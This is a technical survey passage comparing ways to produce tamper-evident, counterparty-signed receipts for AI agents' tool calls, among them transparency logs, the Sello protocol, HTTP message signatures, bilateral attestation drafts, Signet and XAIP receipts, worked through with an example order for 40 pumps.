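If the manufacturer has the receipt, it can submit it to the log itself, as anyone can submit a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log. The supplier's promise matters more when a dishonest operator has the only copy. If the supplier keeps the promise, the owner can find the receipt in the log without the operator's help. But the owner cannot prove that the supplier broke the promise, because the owner has never seen the receipt. On the web, by contrast, someone outside the arrangement nearly always has a copy of the certificate.

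Sello includes the submission and the inclusion proof but sets no deadline. Figuera recommends that a service answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background. An owner who finds no receipt therefore cannot tell whether it is late or will never come.

A designer who adds a deadline should define it more carefully than the original Certificate Transparency specification did. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Maximum Merge Delay* pointed out that the specification's statements on the subject "aren't entirely consistent". A log operator might claim to have met the deadline by signing a root that covers the entry, even before publishing that root. The deadline is useful to the manufacturer only if it means the time by which anyone can fetch both the root and the inclusion proof.

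### From promises to proofs

Certificate Transparency logs are moving away from SCTs that only promise to add a certificate later. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes the newer "static" logs that Let's Encrypt runs. A static log returns the SCT only after it has added the certificate to its tree. The certificate authority waits slightly longer, but there is no merge delay for the log to exceed. The log also puts the entry's position in the SCT's extensions field, so an auditor knows where in the tree to look. Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and to shut them down in February 2026, partly because running them cost nearly a million dollars a year.

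The extra wait can be short. In a reply to Keeler's announcement, Pierre Barre reported that a log built on the same principle handled 3,000 to 4,000 certificates a second, with 99% of requests taking less than a second.

Browsers still don't check the tree. Keeler wrote that Firefox can leave out "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and treat SCTs as counter-signatures. A dishonest static log could therefore sign an SCT for a certificate it never added, and the browser would accept it. The new design mainly helps honest operators, because a slow database can no longer make them break their promise to add a certificate.

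*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes that browsers check the inclusion proof itself. Today an authority signs a certificate and then sends it to logs. Under the proposal, the authority would first add its statement about the website to its own log, then sign the log's new state and ask other parties to co-sign it. Some of these parties are witnesses, and others, called mirrors, also keep a full copy of the entries. The finished certificate would contain the statement, the inclusion proof and the co-signatures. A browser would reject the certificate if the proof was invalid or there were too few co-signatures.

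The main reason for the change is that signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are large. With one standard method, two SCTs and the authority's signature would add 7,260 bytes to a connection. Under the new design, a browser that has already received recent tree hashes in an update needs only the statement and a short inclusion proof, with no signatures.

Google's Chrome team writes in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that it will be "impossible" to issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. Benjamin and colleagues write more cautiously that an authority could still issue an unauthorised certificate, but either browsers would reject it or monitors could discover it. If browsers did not require a mirror's co-signature, monitors might learn only that an entry existed, because the authority could refuse to show it. Chrome and Cloudflare,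 which runs a large network that delivers websites, are testing the certificates on real traffic, with a conventional certificate backing each one. Google plans to start introducing public ones in the first quarter of 2027.

This is a better model for receipts than the SCT. The authority writes the statements and keeps the log, and the supplier could do the same, with witnesses as the independent check. The supplier would add the pump order to its log, have the witnesses co-sign the new root, and return the receipt with the inclusion proof and the co-signatures. The agent could check them immediately. The manufacturer would have no deadline to enforce, and the supplier could not blame a separate log for a missing entry. Benjamin and colleagues also treat an authority's signature on a tree as a binding statement that the authority certified every entry in the tree. Under the same rule, a supplier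 could cover a whole batch of orders with one signature.

A receipt with its proof attached could also be checked after the log had closed. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* gives 398 days as the maximum lifetime of a web certificate at the end of 2025, and operators can close a log once the certificates in it have expired. Benjamin and colleagues would let authorities and mirrors remove entries a set time after expiry, such as six months. A dispute over pumps may arise years after the sale. By then, a manufacturer with only a promise might have no log to check it against, but one that had kept the proof and the co-signed root could still show that the receipt had been logged.

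Collecting co-signatures takes time, although Valsorda's small log collects them in under a second. That delay hardly matters for an order of pumps, but it would slow down an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a row. For those calls, a service could return signed receipts with a deadline and send one set of proofs for the whole batch afterward. The number of logs is a harder problem. Someone monitoring the web under the new design would read each authority's log once, and there are relatively few authorities. A manufacturer with 2,000 suppliers could have 2,000 logs to follow unless the suppliers shared some.

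Neither SCTs nor inclusion proofs would make a supplier log an order. A certificate authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because the major browsers will not accept it, but a supplier can still sell the pumps without logging the order.

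## How is a receipt made, logged and checked, and what does it reveal?

Figuera's protocol, Sello, specifies the whole path of a counterparty's receipt, from the agent's request to the owner's check. It has four defining properties, which Figuera numbers P1 to P4:

- **P1:** The service that receives the agent's call signs the receipt, with a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds.
- **P2:** The service encrypts the contents so that only the owner can read them.
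- **P3:** The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log whose state witnesses co-sign.
- **P4:** The owner finds its receipts in the log with a value it computes from the agent's access token.

Each property depends on the others to be useful. Without encryption, a public log would show everyone the manufacturer's orders. If the log were private, the manufacturer would have to trust whoever ran it. An owner gets little use from a public log if it cannot find its own receipts among everyone else's.

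### From the order to the log

An access token is a string that an agent presents with each request to show that it has permission. In Sello the token is a signed document. Its issuer includes the owner's public encryption key and can add a list of logs. When the agent sends the order for 40 pumps, the supplier's service goes through these steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and takes the manufacturer's public key from it.
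2. It accepts the order, or refuses it under its own rules.
3. It writes the body of the receipt, which describes the request and the result.
4. It encrypts the body with the manufacturer's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted body and a short readable header with its own private key.
6. It submits the signed receipt to a log from the token's list, or to one of its own choice if the token has no list.
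7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

Figuera writes the result as a formula:

```
receipt = COSE_Sign1( HPKE.Seal_pk_owner(body), sk_service )
```

Here *pk_owner* is the manufacturer's public key and *sk_service* is the supplier's private signing key. HPKE is a standard method of encrypting to a public key, and COSE_Sign1 is a compact binary format for a document with one signature. For the pump order, the receipt would contain:

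| Field | Content for the pump order | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature algorithm and Sello version | Ed25519; 0.1.0 | Everyone |
| Key identifier | Which of the supplier's keys signed | Everyone |
| Token reference | SHA-256 hash of the agent's access token | Everyone |
| Log address | The log that holds the receipt | Everyone |
| Agent identifier | A text derived from the token's hash | Owner |
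| Action type | "tools/call" | Owner |
| Input hash | SHA-256 hash of the order | Owner |
| Output hash | SHA-256 hash of the supplier's confirmation | Owner |
| Result | "success"; the alternatives are "error" and "denied" | Owner |
| Timestamp | The time by the supplier's clock | Owner |
| Service-defined fields | Anything the supplier wants to add | Owner |

The required fields do not contain the number 40. Figuera uses hashes to keep receipts small and to limit what an owner can reconstruct without separate access to the order. The manufacturer therefore needs a copy of the order as well as the receipt. It can get one from the operator or the supplier without trusting either, because an altered copy would have a different hash. If the supplier produces an order for 60 and the hash does not match, the manufacturer can replace 60 with 40 and hash the order again. This works only if the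 manufacturer knows every other character of the order, including any random reference number. A supplier that wanted its receipts to be useful in disputes would do better to write the quantity in the optional fields.

### How the owner finds and checks it

The manufacturer hashes the agent's access token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that token reference. For each entry, it then checks that:

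- the log address in the header matches the log that returned the entry;
- the inclusion proof leads to a root that witnesses have co-signed;
- a registry of services lists the key identifier as the supplier's;
- the signature verifies with the public key from that registry;
- the body decrypts with the manufacturer's private key.

Decryption uses the header as an additional input, so it fails if the header has changed. Otherwise, another service could copy the supplier's encrypted text, sign it with its own key and pass it off as its own receipt. In Sello, that service's header would contain a different key identifier, so decryption would fail.

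The registry is a signed file that links each key identifier to a service and its public key. Whoever maintains the file could list a false key as the supplier's, and a forger's receipts would then pass every later check. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects later versions to use an established system for proving a service's identity.

### Who controls the key in the token

The supplier can tell whose agent is calling only from the token, and it cannot let the agent choose the encryption key, because a dishonest operator would supply its own. The issuer signs the token, so if the operator replaces the manufacturer's key in it, the signature no longer verifies. Someone who steals the token and uses it unchanged cannot redirect the receipts either. Figuera searched the main token standards and found no earlier design that used a token to carry a key for this purpose.

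This protects the manufacturer only if the operator does not control the issuer. A vendor that hosts agents for many customers might also issue their tokens, and it could put its own encryption key in each one. The supplier would find the token valid and encrypt the receipt to the vendor, so the manufacturer could not read it. The vendor could hide the receipt, but it still could not change 40 to 60, because the supplier's signature covers the encrypted text.

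According to Sello's README, each service's settings specify the issuer whose signatures it accepts, so the vendor cannot make itself an issuer without the supplier's cooperation. A manufacturer should find out which issuer a service accepts before relying on its receipts. Ideally the manufacturer would issue the tokens itself, or at least give its encryption key directly to the issuer.

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, but its rules only partly fit Sello. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a service's designated authorisation server issues tokens that are each valid for one service. The supplier may run that server or leave it to another organisation. A vendor hosting the agent would not normally issue the tokens, but the authorisation server would still have to obtain the manufacturer's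 key. If it got the key from the agent's software, the vendor could again substitute its own. Instead, an employee of the manufacturer could register the key on the page where they approve the agent's access.

Searching the log is harder because Sello's search requires the token's exact bytes. The authorisation server sends the token to the agent's software, so the manufacturer may never see it. An agent that renewed its token every hour at each of 20 suppliers would use 480 tokens a day, and the manufacturer would need the hash of every one. The issuer could send the hashes directly to the manufacturer, but Sello has no step for this.

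An agent may also use a credential without an encryption key. Under the Model Context Protocol, authorisation is optional, and programs that communicate locally rather than over the web should take their credentials from their environment. If such a credential is a simple password, the service has no key to encrypt a receipt with. If the agent orders through a second account whose token does include a key, the manufacturer's search will miss the receipt, and the manufacturer may not have the key to decrypt it either.

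### Revoking a stolen key

A thief who copies the supplier's signing key can make receipts that pass verification and put any time in them. Sello therefore uses the log time, not the time in the receipt, to decide whether a key was still valid. The registry lists each revoked key with a revocation time, and the owner rejects any receipt signed with that key and logged at or after that time. Receipts logged earlier remain valid, so a supplier can retire a key without invalidating years of records.

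Suppose a thief copies the supplier's key on 1 March. The supplier notices on 8 March, and the registry lists the key as revoked from noon that day.

| Receipt | Time in the receipt | Log time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 20 February | 20 February | Accepted |
| Forged and backdated | 25 February | 10 March | Rejected |
| Forged and backdated | 25 February | 4 March | Accepted |
| Genuine, but slow to reach the log | 8 March, 11:58 | 8 March, 12:03 | Rejected |

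The rule stops the thief from using the key after the revocation time, but not during the week before. The registry could move the revocation time back to 1 March, but the manufacturer would then have to reject every genuine receipt logged that week. A limit on the gap between a receipt's stated time and its log time would catch the forgery of 4 March, which was logged seven days after its stated time, but not a forgery the thief had dated honestly. Owners may also keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so one who downloaded it just before noon on 8 March could keep accepting forgeries until the next day.

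Log time is only as trustworthy as the log's clock. Sello's reference log is Rekor, the transparency log of the software-signing project Sigstore. In the first version of Rekor, according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, log time comes from the log's internal clock and is not part of the hash tree. The log's operator could therefore change it undetected, since witnesses check only the tree. However, the log signs the time it gives out, so an owner who saved that signature could expose a later change.

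Rekor's second version no longer provides signed timestamps. Clients get them from a separate timestamp authority, which signs a statement that a particular signature existed at a particular time. If a supplier attached such a statement to each receipt, neither a thief with the supplier's key nor the log's operator could backdate a receipt alone.

The new version also suits Sello poorly in other ways. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that this version has no search index and no longer accepts entries of the COSE type, the format of Sello's receipts. Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version as the default on its public log for the foreseeable future. Figuera warns that even with the first version, searching by token reference may require extra software. Sello's README lists checking proofs from the live Rekor log as future work, but developers can already run the protocol with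 a separate log server.

### What it costs to run

Figuera timed Sello on an Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log inside the same program. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts each, receipts took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create and about 0.28 milliseconds to verify. About one receipt in a hundred took longer than 1.5 milliseconds to create. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes long, including a 282-byte encrypted body and a 112-byte header. The size does not depend on the length of the order, because the receipt contains only a hash of the order.

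For 100,000 receipts a day, the services would need about 45 seconds of processor time in total. The owner would need about 32 seconds, at the 0.32 milliseconds per receipt that Figuera measured for large batches. The receipts would take up 46.7 megabytes. The mock log's inclusion proofs were 253 bytes long, but a real proof in a log of a million entries can contain 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Proofs of that size would add another 64 megabytes a day.

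These amounts are trivial for a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a day. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, and the computing required is unlikely to be the reason. The measurements leave out the wait for a real log to respond, which can be much longer than the cryptography takes. Sigstore says Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches.

### What outsiders can see

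Encryption hides the pump order, but the header remains public. A competitor could count the supplier's receipts each day to see when it was busy or slack, and count the different token references to estimate roughly how many agents were buying from it. If an agent used the same token at several services, anyone could track the agent from the pump supplier to a freight company and a bank, without necessarily knowing who owned it. The Model Context Protocol's rule of one service per token would prevent this tracking.

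The hashes of the order and the confirmation are inside the encrypted body, so the public cannot test guesses against them. But if the manufacturer shows an outsider the decrypted body, the outsider can test guesses and might work out a price the manufacturer wants to keep secret. The token reference is a public hash, so Figuera requires every token to include at least 128 bits of randomness, which is too much to guess.

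Anyone who has the token can compute its hash and find all the receipts filed under it. The receipts show how many orders the agent placed and when, but not what the orders say. The operator and the supplier both handle the token, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers may obtain tokens from the agent's software or from a server that has cached or logged them. The search still works after the token has expired, for as long as the log exists.

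Figuera suggests private information retrieval as a remedy. These techniques let someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's operator learning which entry it was. They would prevent a log's operator from working out which receipts belong to the manufacturer by seeing which token references it searches for. But they would not solve the problem for which Figuera proposes them, because someone with a stolen token could make the same private search, and the headers are public anyway.

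Removing the token reference from the header would work better. The owner would then download every new entry and try to decrypt it, so a stolen token would not help anyone find receipts, and the log's operator would learn nothing from the owner's searches. If 1,000 owners shared a log and each generated 100,000 receipts a day, every owner would have to download 46.7 gigabytes a day. Trying to decrypt all 100 million entries would take up to eight hours of processor time at Sello's verification speed. That workload might be acceptable to a bank but probably not to a small manufacturer.

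### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

European data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data once they no longer need it. An order for pumps may contain only a purchasing clerk's name, but receipts from an agent that books travel or medical appointments would be much more sensitive. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed a similar conflict between erasure and blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines apply to transparency logs only by analogy, but blockchains are also append-only records, and many parties may hold copies of them.

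The EDPB treats encrypted or hashed personal data as still personal. Identifiers and other metadata may also be personal data if they help identify someone. An organisation cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, and if the designers provided no way to delete it, the organisation may have to delete the whole chain. If personal data must go on a chain, the EDPB prefers an entry that only proves the data existed, such as a hash made with a secret key. The data itself should be stored where the organisation can delete it.

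Sello puts the encrypted body in the log, so an owner can erase it only by destroying the private key. According to the EDPB, this makes the data unintelligible until someone breaks the encryption, provided nobody has already copied the key. The EDPB also warns that even the best encryption will become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely. Sello's encryption uses X25519, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break, so anyone who saves a copy of the log today might be able to decrypt it later.

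Figuera describes the owner's key as long-term. If a travel company used one key for everything and destroyed it to erase one customer's booking, it would lose access to all its other receipts. But the token includes the key, so the company could use a new key pair for each customer and destroy only the key for the booking it wants to erase. The supplier and the operator might still have their own copies of the booking, which they would have to delete separately.

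A log could follow the EDPB's preference more closely by holding only a salted hash, which includes a secret random value. The supplier or a storage company would keep the encrypted receipt and delete it on request. The owner would then depend on that company to produce the receipt, a dependence that Sello's public log avoids.

It is not clear that either approach would satisfy the law. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for not giving more guidance on when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous.

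### Showing a receipt to someone else

In the dispute over the pumps, the manufacturer may have to convince an arbitrator as well as itself. Sello makes this harder than necessary because the supplier signs the encrypted text. If the manufacturer hands over only the decrypted body, the arbitrator cannot connect it to the signature.

The manufacturer could give the arbitrator its private key, but the arbitrator could then read every other receipt encrypted to that key. Sello's README mentions a "delegated viewer key" as an alternative to the owner's key. Figuera sketches a future version in which the service encrypts each receipt to both the owner and a regulator. That would work for a reader chosen before the order, but not for an arbitrator appointed after the dispute begins.

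The encryption method itself allows a narrower disclosure. For each receipt, HPKE creates a new temporary key pair and combines it with the manufacturer's public key to produce a secret unique to that receipt. The manufacturer can recompute this secret with its private key and give it to the arbitrator, who can then decrypt only that receipt. The manufacturer could not practically find a false secret that turned an honest supplier's 60 into 40, because the encrypted text includes a check value that would almost certainly fail.

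A supplier and an owner working together might be able to deceive someone else, such as an insurer. Sello's cipher does not rule out an encrypted text constructed to decrypt differently with two different secrets. To prevent this, the owner would also have to prove that the revealed secret came from the public key in the token. Such proofs exist and don't expose the private key, but Figuera's protocol does not include one.

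Changing the receipt's format would be simpler. The supplier could add a salted hash of the readable body to the header and put the salt inside the encrypted body. The manufacturer would give the body and the salt to the arbitrator, who would hash them and compare the result with the hash in the signed header. Neither side would have to reveal a key, and the supplier could not claim that it had signed an encrypted text without knowing its contents.

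The arbitrator would still see only a hash of the order, so the manufacturer would have to supply the order too. It might also need to supply the access token, to show that the receipt concerned its own agent. It should do so only after the token has expired, because the arbitrator could use a valid token to order pumps.

### A signed web response

A manufacturer that runs its own agent needs this mechanism less, because the receipt does not have to pass through an operator that the manufacturer distrusts. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a general way to sign messages in HTTP, the protocol that websites and most online services use. A server can sign its response and parts of the request with a single signature. In one example, a server that is too busy to handle a request signs its refusal together with the request's method, path and content hash.

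For the pump order, the supplier could sign a text like this:

```
"@status": 201
"content-digest": (hash of the confirmation)
"@authority";req: (the supplier's host name)
"@method";req: POST
"@path";req: /orders
"content-digest";req: (hash of the order for 40 pumps)
"@signature-params": (list of the items above);
    created=(time of signing);keyid=(the supplier's key)
```

The lines marked "req" describe the request, and the status code 201 means the server created something, in this case an order. The response does not repeat the request, so the agent has to keep a copy of the order to check the signature. An arbitrator who has the order, the confirmation and the signature can check them without decrypting anything.

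The signature can cover the order's contents only if the agent sends a hash of them in a field called Content-Digest. Without this field, the supplier's signature shows that an order arrived, but not how many pumps it was for. A supplier that wants its receipts to be useful should therefore reject orders without the field. It should also compute the hash itself, because otherwise a dishonest agent could order 60 pumps but attach the hash of an order for 40, and the signed response would appear to confirm 40. If a gateway changes the request on the way and the supplier signs the changed version, the signature will not match even an honest agent's copy.

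Backman and colleagues describe the standard as a toolkit, and each application has to decide what its signatures must cover. They also use the word "signature" for codes made with a shared secret key, which can't serve as receipts because either side could have made them. An agent can request a signed response with the Accept-Signature field, but this negotiation is optional.

The standard does not use a log, and the supplier sets the signing time. The manufacturer could get an independent time from a timestamp authority. Sigstore recommends having the authority sign the signature, not the document, to show when the signature existed. The public would learn nothing about the order, and the manufacturer could delete its records without leaving a permanent copy in a log.

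The main drawback is that the signed response goes only to the agent, so a vendor running the agent can discard it. The supplier could also send a copy to an address that the manufacturer registered when it opened its account. That would bypass the vendor without a special token or a public log, but the manufacturer would have to rely on the supplier to send every copy.

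## What changes when the requester and the service both sign?

In Sello and in a signed web response, only the supplier signs. If the agent orders 40 pumps and the supplier's service records 400, the receipt for 400 will pass every check. To fix this, the agent's side can sign the order before sending it, and the supplier can include the signed order in the receipt.

### How a supplier could write 400 for 40

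The supplier computes the hash of the order that goes into a Sello receipt. A dishonest supplier can therefore make up an order for 400 pumps that the agent never placed, hash it and sign the receipt. The access token does not prevent this, because the agent sends it to the supplier with the request.

The manufacturer would notice that its own copy of the order, for 40, has a different hash. But the mismatch shows only that the two sides hold different orders. The hashes would also differ if the agent had ordered 400 and its operator had later changed the copy to 40. An arbitrator would have a signed statement from the supplier and an unsigned one from the manufacturer, so the receipt could make the false figure of 400 look more credible.

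If the agent signs its orders, a receipt for 400 needs the agent's signature on an order for 400, which the supplier can't produce without the agent's key. The supplier could include the genuine order for 40 and confirm 400, but anyone comparing the two parts of the receipt would see the discrepancy. The same comparison reveals honest mistakes, such as software misreading the quantity.

A supplier could also reuse the signed order for 40 pumps ten times and bill for 400. To prevent this, the agent adds a *nonce*, a value it never uses twice, to each order before signing, so each signed order supports only one sale.

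The agent's signature also protects the supplier. A manufacturer whose agent signed an order for 400 can't plausibly claim that the agent ordered 40. However, the operator usually controls the agent's key, so the signature shows what the operator's systems sent, not what the manufacturer wanted. If the manufacturer had told the vendor operating the agent to buy 40, it would still owe the supplier an explanation, but it could use the signed order to show that the error arose on the vendor's side.

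### A four-step exchange

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, builds a full procedure around two signatures. It is an Internet-Draft for agents of different organisations that deal with each other directly. Mih published version 01 on 19 July 2026 and version 03 on 28 October. In version 01, the pump order would go through four steps:

1. **Request attestation.** The manufacturer's side signs a statement that contains a hash of the order, the supplier's name, a nonce, the time and a validity period. The statement is valid only for that supplier and only during that period.
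2. **Constraint check.** The supplier verifies who signed the request and tests the order against its own fixed rules. It does this at the point where the order takes effect, such as the order database, not at a gateway in front of it.
3. **Action attestation.** The supplier signs a statement that contains a hash of the request attestation, the result of each check and the outcome. The outcome is one of eight, including "executed", "denied" and "escalated", which means that the supplier passed the decision to a person.
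4. **Acknowledgment.** Each side signs a statement that it has received the other's attestation.

The supplier may issue only one action attestation for each request, so it can't use one signed order to claim ten sales. Mih also recommends that the parties register their statements in a transparency log. The signatures bind the two firms to each other even without a log, but registration helps a bank or an auditor who trusts neither of them.

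Firms have long exchanged signed delivery receipts under messaging standards such as AS2 and AS4. Mih argues that these receipts show that a message arrived but not what the recipient did about it. The action attestation adds that information, but only as the supplier reports it.

An acknowledgment confirms that the requester received the service's answer, not that it agrees with it. Suppose the supplier refuses the order, saying that the manufacturer has exceeded its credit limit, and the manufacturer acknowledges the refusal. The manufacturer can't later claim that the supplier never replied, but it can still dispute that it was over the limit by signing a further statement linked to the first.

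Version 01 leaves the exact format of all four messages to a later revision, which must use a standard method of writing the data. Two firms working from version 01 alone would have to agree on a method themselves, or their hashes of the same order might differ.

### Recording the checks and the refusals

Suppose the supplier has three rules: the buyer's account must be open, an order may not exceed 100 pumps, and the price must be within the buyer's credit limit. Under Mih's draft, the supplier puts a hash of the whole rule list, including the 100-pump limit, into the action attestation. If it refuses an order for 400 pumps, it can't later claim that the limit was 30, because the altered list would have a different hash.

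The supplier must also report "pass", "fail" or "not evaluated" for every rule on the list, with a reason for each "not evaluated". This prevents it from reporting only the convenient results. An auditor would need the list itself to detect a missing result, because the list's hash does not reveal how many rules it contains. The auditor could then use the hash to confirm that the list was the right one. Mih's claim that any party holding the hash can detect a missing result is therefore too optimistic.

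The hash also can't show that the supplier applied its rules to the right data. If the supplier looked up the wrong credit balance, its rule would give the wrong answer even though the list was genuine. Mih therefore recommends that the supplier include a hash of the data it consulted for each rule. The draft does not require this because the data varies too much between systems. Without that hash, it may be impossible to tell later which balance the supplier used.

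In this design, a refused order carries the same signatures as a sale. If the manufacturer's factory stops for lack of pumps, the manufacturer can prove that it ordered them on Monday and that the supplier refused. The supplier can prove that its limit worked, and its evidence includes the manufacturer's signature. Sello can also record that a service denied a request, but its required fields do not include the rule behind the denial, and the buyer does not sign anything.

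Recorded refusals are useful for checking claims about an agent's conduct. If a supplier blocks an agent's attempt to order 400 pumps, there is no invoice or delivery note, so the signed refusal may be the only evidence outside the operator's control that the agent tried. Mih expects a pattern of blocked attempts to damage a buyer's reputation, so some buyers may be reluctant to acknowledge them.

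### When the agent's side cannot sign

Many buyers' agents will have no suitable signing key for years. Mih allows the supplier to serve them anyway if its policy explicitly permits this. The supplier signs its own attestation and adds a marker for reduced assurance in place of the missing request, so anyone who reads the record later can see that only one side signed.

For the pump order, such a record is no better than an ordinary service-signed receipt, because the supplier could again write 400 instead of 40. A dishonest supplier could also use the marker as an excuse, by discarding the signed order for 40, writing a record for 400 and claiming that the agent had been unable to sign. A manufacturer whose agent always signs should therefore state in its contract that unsigned orders are invalid.

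A companion draft, Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, updated on 24 November, grades records by how much the other side contributed:

- *unilateral_fallback*: only the party that started the exchange has signed.
- *acknowledged_receipt*: the other party has acknowledged receiving the request but has not signed a result.
- *full_bilateral*: both parties have signed, and the second signature covers a result.

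The check behind these grades is weaker than their names suggest, because software derives each grade from the fields in the record without fetching the other party's statement or verifying its signature. A buyer could get the top grade by entering a made-up hash of the right length and marking the result as signed. Mih leaves the signature check to another layer, so an auditor who sees *full_bilateral* should still ask for the supplier's signed statement.

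### Exchanges that nobody finishes

One side may get the other's signature and then withhold its own, which is a form of suppression. Version 01 of the bilateral draft defines three outcomes for an exchange that stops halfway:

| Outcome | What happened to the pump order | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| *delivery_unconfirmed* | The manufacturer sent the signed order but could not confirm that it arrived | The manufacturer signed an order; the supplier may never have received it |
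| *counterparty_timeout* | The order arrived, but the supplier did not countersign before it expired | The supplier had a chance to respond and did not |
| *countersign_refused* | The supplier received the order and explicitly refused to countersign | The supplier knew of the order but would not commit itself to a record |

Refusing to countersign is different from refusing to sell. A supplier that declines an order signs an action attestation with its decision, while a supplier that refuses to countersign leaves it unclear whether it will send the pumps. Mih also counts it against a firm if it fails to countersign a request already made, but not if it declines to take part before any request obliges it to.

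The manufacturer attaches these labels itself, so they need support from elsewhere. A logged request with one of the labels shows that the manufacturer had signed the order by a certain time. Mih calls it "admissible evidence that the attempt was made", but it proves less than that, because the manufacturer could have logged the order and never sent it.

An optional relay could supply the missing evidence of delivery. It passes on the statements without being able to read them, issues delivery receipts and must record hashes of the receipts in a public log. Mih recommends that the recipient's system also countersign the receipts. If it did, *counterparty_timeout* would be good evidence that the supplier had ignored an order. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have only the relay's receipt to show that the order was delivered or, if it used no relay, only its own claim.

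### Signet and its two keys

Signet is an open-source toolkit for signing the tool calls of AI agents, including calls made through the Model Context Protocol. In its first version the agent signed each request but the server did not check the signature. Its developer, willamhou, in *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, describes how version 0.4 added a second signature. For the pump order, the combined record would look like this:

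```
agent's part
  tool            place_order
  order hash      SHA-256 of the parameters, including "40"
  agent key       the agent's public key
  signature       made with the agent's private key

server's part
  response hash   SHA-256 of the supplier's confirmation
  server key      the supplier's public key
  time            when the server responded
  signature       made with the supplier's private key
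```

Before acting on the order, the supplier's server makes six checks. The signature must be valid, the agent's key must be on the server's list of trusted keys, and the request must be recent (no more than 300 seconds old in the example). The agent must also have addressed the request to this server, and the tool's name and the parameters must match what the agent signed. Willamhou says all six checks take about 50 microseconds, so the extra signature should not noticeably delay an order.

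The developer, willamhou, gives the example of a purchase order in which the agent sends a price of 100 but the server may have received 10,000. If both sides sign, willamhou writes, "the signatures tell you who's right". The signatures do prove what the agent ordered, but only if someone has kept the order itself, because the record contains only its hash. They can't show whether the supplier shipped the goods it confirmed.

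*5 things missing from your AI agent audit logs*, by willamhou, explains that version 0.10 added a signed outcome. The server can record that it verified, rejected or executed a request, or that the request failed. If the server signs "executed", the signature is valid whatever the agent observed, and it becomes invalid only if someone changes the word afterward. The article is therefore wrong to claim that the signature is invalid when the server logs "executed" but the agent observed "failed".

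Whether this record is counterparty evidence depends on where the server's key is kept. If the supplier installs Signet's library in its ordering service and keeps the key there, the second signature comes from the supplier. The manufacturer then gets a receipt that contains its agent's signed order, which protects against a false quantity better than Sello does.

In the set-up that willamhou recommends for a pilot, however, the operator creates both keys and starts a proxy that uses both. Signet won't start if the two keys are the same, but it can't check whether they belong to different people. In the sample list of trusted keys, the owner of each is given as "you". If the operator ran this proxy between its agent and the pump supplier, every record would have two valid signatures, neither made by the supplier. The operator could replace 40 with 400 in both parts.

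Before version 0.10, the proxy created a new server key each time it started, so an outsider could not link a record to a known server, even when the server was independent. Version 0.10 lets the server keep its key, but someone must still write the list of trusted keys by hand, and the manufacturer should not rely on its operator to do it.

### Why Figuera scored Signet "no"

Figuera calls Signet the closest existing system to Sello. Figuera's comparison table gives Signet version 0.10 a "no" for receiver-side signing, even though Figuera describes Signet's server-held key. The table's notes explain the "partial" for encryption but not the "no" for signing.

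Figuera's "no" for Signet probably follows from the definition of receiver-side signing, which excludes any gateway or proxy under the operator's control. The pilot set-up for version 0.10 fails this test because the operator's proxy holds both keys. The tool directory Glama similarly describes version 0.11 as offering to co-sign server responses "when you control both sides". The "no" is defensible if Figuera was judging Signet by how its users were likely to run it.

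But the paper does not make that argument. Its stated objections to Signet are that the encryption key is not separate from the signing identity, there is no public log, and users have to edit the list of trusted keys by hand. None of these objections is about who signs the response. The table also has a "partial" grade for properties that fall short of the full definition, which would suit a system that passes in one set-up and fails in another.

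Sello would fail the same test if the operator ran the service. An operator could put its own Sello-enabled server between the agent and the pump supplier and sign every receipt there, using the same software as an honest supplier. A "yes" for Sello is therefore correct only if the service is independent, and in that case Signet deserves a "yes" too. Whichever system the manufacturer uses, it should ask who controls the second key.

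### XAIP receipts and the party that delegated the call

A second signature can also come from the agent's own side. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines a record that the agent signs after using a tool. The draft's "caller", the party that delegated the job to the agent, may sign the same record. The tool does not have to sign, so an agent can produce these records without cooperation from the services it uses.

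Suppose the manufacturer's planning software tells the purchasing agent to buy 40 pumps, and the agent uses the supplier's ordering tool. The agent records hashes of the order and the response, along with whether the call succeeded and how long it took. The agent and the planning software both sign this record. Because both signers are on the manufacturer's side, the record may help the manufacturer find out which of its own programs changed 40 to 400, but the supplier has not confirmed anything.

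The signed fields don't reliably identify the supplier. They include the tool's name, such as "place_order", but two suppliers could use the same name. Xkumakichi lists this as a known limitation, along with the lack of a nonce. Without a nonce, two calls with the same contents and timing produce identical records, so nobody can tell whether the agent made one call or two.

The same format can produce counterparty evidence if the agent that does the work belongs to the supplier. The manufacturer's agent would delegate the order to the supplier's agent, which would enter the order in the supplier's system and sign the record. The manufacturer's agent would then sign as the caller. The record would carry a signature from each firm, but its accuracy would still depend on the supplier's agent reporting the outcome truthfully.

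Even then, the signatures come in a less useful sequence than in Signet or Mih's exchange, because the manufacturer signs only after the supplier's agent has finished the job. If the agent has entered 400 pumps instead of 40, the manufacturer can refuse to sign, but it has no signed order for 40 to show an arbitrator. The supplier can still publish the record with only its own signature, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about what the order said.

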